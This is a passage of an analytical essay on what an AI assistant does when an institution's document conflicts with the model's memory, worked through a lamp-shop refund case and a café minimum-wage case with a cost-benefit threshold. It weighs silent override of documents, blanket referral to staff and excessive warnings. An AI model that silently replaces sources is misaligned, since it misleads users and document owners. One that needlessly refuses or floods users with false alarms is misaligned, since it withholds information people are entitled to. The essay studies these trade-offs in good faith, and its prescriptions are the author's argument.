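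Another policy is to use whichever source is more likely to be right. Many of the research systems described earlier work this way, including TRACE and the probability correction in ClashEval. The best argument for it is that people who ask about the minimum wage want the actual minimum wage, and the document is only a means of finding it. If the model can judge its sources well, this policy produces the most correct answers.

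Models often judge documents badly when facts have changed. If a model replaces a document's answer with its own without saying so, the user thinks the answer came from the document, and the document's owner never learns that it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related argument against letting models choose which instructions to obey. If OpenAI trained models to decide according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Facts are easier to settle than morals, but thousands of institutions may use the same model. If it overruled their documents from memory, they would all be exposed to the same mistakes.

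A model can also give the document's answer and disclose its doubt, without replacing the official text. Neither developer has adopted this as an explicit rule for outdated documents, but it fits their principles on honesty better than staying silent about the doubt, and it resembles what Cattan and colleagues recommend for outdated search results. A model that does this will sometimes cast doubt on a page that is correct.

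The most cautious policy is to decline and refer the user to a person, as UCLA's BruinChat does when its confidence is low. This makes sense for questions about a visa or a large financial aid award, where a wrong answer could do lasting damage. It also fits the 2025 Model Spec, which ranks no answer above a wrong answer but below a right answer with a hedge.

An assistant that refers users to staff instead of answering withholds information that may be correct, often when offices are closed. The staff member may also look up the same outdated page. Referral helps only if the staff member has a better source than the assistant or the authority to decide.

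### A refund policy and a minimum wage

Suppose the lamp shop's returns page gives 30 days, but the figure in the model's memory is 60. In a second hypothetical case, a café in New York City has a 2024 staff handbook that lists the legal minimum wage as $16 an hour. A worker asks the café's assistant in May 2026 what the minimum is, and the model's memory includes a rise to $17 that January.

| Policy | Answer about the refund | Answer about the wage |
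|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 30 days | $16 |
| Likelier source | 30 or 60 days, depending on the model's confidence | Probably $17, with no mention of the handbook's figure |
| Disclosure | 30 days, but it may be 60 | $16 in the handbook, but the legal minimum may now be $17 |
| Referral | Ask the shop's staff | Ask payroll |

On the refund question, the model should defer to the returns page, because that page sets the rule and the model's memory is very little evidence against it. Mentioning 60 days would give the customer nothing reliable to act on. She might wait too long to return the lamp and then complain, with some justification, that the shop's assistant had misled her.

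The model should reconsider if its doubt comes from the shop's documents rather than from its own memory. An end date that has passed, or a second page that gives 60 days for earlier orders, is evidence about this shop's policy. The customer's order date may show which rule applies.

The model should tell the worker that the handbook's wage figure may be out of date. The café's handbook reports the minimum wage but doesn't set it. The model has a specific reason to doubt the figure because the handbook dates from 2024, and the worker could lose money by accepting an old rate. A good answer would be: "The 2024 staff handbook gives $16 an hour, but the city's minimum may have risen to $17 in January 2026. Payroll or the state labor department can confirm the current rate."

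The model shouldn't simply answer $17, because its information may be out of date and different rules apply to some workers, such as tipped staff. If the operator allows web searches, the model should open the labor department's page before answering. It can then give the current rate from an official source and add that the handbook has a different figure. The page is much better evidence of the wage than the handbook or the model's memory, though it has no authority to direct the model.

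The same handbook can call for both responses. If the worker asks what the café pays new staff and the handbook gives $18, the model should accept that figure, even if it learned a different one from an old job advertisement. The café can set its own pay as long as it meets the legal minimum.

### When a warning is worth giving

A rough calculation shows why the two cases differ. Let *q* be the probability that the document is wrong, *B* the average benefit of a warning when it is wrong, and *C* the average cost of a warning when it is right. A warning is worth giving when

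*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*

which is the same as

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The figures here are invented. If the café pays $1 an hour too little for 30 hours a week, the worker loses $120 in four weeks. If half of the workers who get a warning follow it up and recover the money, *B* is $60. If a needless warning wastes $5 worth of the worker's and payroll's time, the threshold is 5/65, or about 8%. Given a handbook from 2024 and a remembered increase since then, the chance that the figure is out of date might be 90%, which is far above the threshold, so the model should warn the worker.

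For a $50 lamp, with the same cost and the same share of customers following up, *B* is $25 and the threshold is 5/30, or about 17%. But a mismatch with the model's memory is such weak evidence about a shop's own policy that *q*, the chance that the page is outdated, might be only 2%. The warning would then cost far more than it was worth. The thresholds differ by only a factor of two, so most of the difference between the two cases comes from *q*.

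A model can't calculate *q* precisely, and the calculation leaves out the trust an institution loses if its assistant often raises false alarms. But it still gives operators a reason to set different rules for different subjects. A warning about tax or immigration may be worthwhile even when an error is unlikely, while one about a shop's opening hours usually isn't.

### The case against disclosure

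Official documents are often right when they contradict a model's output, especially about changes made after the model's training ended. People may trust a model's mistaken warning about a document because it sounds careful.

False alarms could easily outnumber useful warnings. Suppose an assistant gets 5,000 questions a month, and the model's memory conflicts with the documents on 200 of them. If the documents are right in 83% of those cases, a model that discloses every conflict will give 166 needless warnings and 34 useful ones. Many users who get a needless warning will phone the office, creating work the assistant was supposed to prevent. Others will give up, especially if they find official language difficult or are reading in a second language.

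The institution also has a legitimate interest in controlling its own policy. A university that has just tightened a deadline doesn't want its assistant to add that the deadline used to be later. Users could also manipulate the assistant into agreeing that a page is outdated, either by insisting on it repeatedly or by claiming to be the manager responsible for the page. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz includes such claims of authority among the questions the constitution raises.

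These are good arguments against a model that comments on every disagreement, but they are much weaker against one that warns users only about rules made outside the institution, and only when it has a specific reason, such as an old review date or a known change in the law. Suppose 150 of the 200 disagreements concern the institution's own rules, and its documents are right in 147 of those. The other 50 concern outside rules, and the documents are wrong in 31. Limiting warnings to the second group cuts needless warnings from 166 to 19 and still catches 31 of the 34 errors. Real proportions will vary by institution.

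A warning is less confusing if it identifies the figure in doubt, explains why it is in doubt and names someone who can settle the matter. New York City's general notice told users to check everything, which gave them no idea where to start. The model also should not present its memory as the new official answer.

Warning users that a document seems wrong leaves the institution in control of its policy, because the assistant still gives the document's answer and the owner still decides whether to change the text. An operator could reasonably turn off warnings about its own rules, but it has a much weaker case for turning off warnings about legal minimums, because it can't lower those minimums and its employees bear the loss if the figure is wrong.

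### Reporting the doubt to the owner

The model should also report its doubt to the document owner, who can correct the page for everyone. A report doesn't burden users, so the model can report doubts that are too small to justify a warning. The lamp shop's assistant could tell the customer "30 days" without mentioning any doubt and still record that the model recalled 60. If the page failed to update during the last sync, that record might be the first sign of the failure.

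Page owners will soon ignore reports that aren't sorted. The 150 disagreements about the institution's own rules may involve only a dozen pages, so the software should group them by page and send each owner one message. Reports about law, pay or benefits should come first. Once an owner confirms a page, the system should store the confirmation date and show it to the model, which then has good reason to stop raising the same doubt. A later change in the law would justify a new report.

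An assistant can report a doubtful document only if the operator gives it a way to. 日本時事新聞 reports that the October 2026 Model Spec encourages a model to raise disagreements with authorized decisions through proper channels where they exist. That guidance is about human oversight of AI, but the same approach suits a doubtful document. The 2025 version forbids a model to act as a law enforcer or to become a whistleblower on its own initiative. The café's assistant should therefore send its report to the handbook's owner rather than file a complaint with the labor department.

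In the wage example, reporting the error can't replace warning the worker who asked, because the warning protects the worker until the page changes. The owner may take weeks to respond, and a dishonest employer may prefer to leave the old figure in place.

### Whether models follow the published rules

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and promises to report such differences in the documents it publishes with its models.

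OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* tests models against the company's own rules, using prompts based on individual sections of the Spec and another model to grade the replies. For the published results, testers collected 20 replies to each prompt, had the grader score each reply five times and took the median. Some prompts cover the chain of command or avoiding errors, but a score for either section would combine many situations, so it wouldn't show how a model handles an outdated handbook.

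The experiments on conflicting documents measure how often a model adopts a document's answer, but few of them check whether it warns the user. The small Qwen model's behavior is somewhat concerning, because it usually repeated documents it had marked as doubtful. But Ahmed and colleagues had told it to follow the document, so their test doesn't show what it would have done if told to disclose its doubts.

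A direct test would use pairs of documents that are identical except that one is out of date. Half the pairs would contain an institution's own rules and half rules made elsewhere. The model would have a tool for reporting errors, and graders would record its answer, any warning to the user and any report to the document's owner. A model that questioned every document would do well on outdated documents and badly on current ones, while one that always deferred would do the reverse. Graders would need the correct policy for each case so they don't rely on memory.
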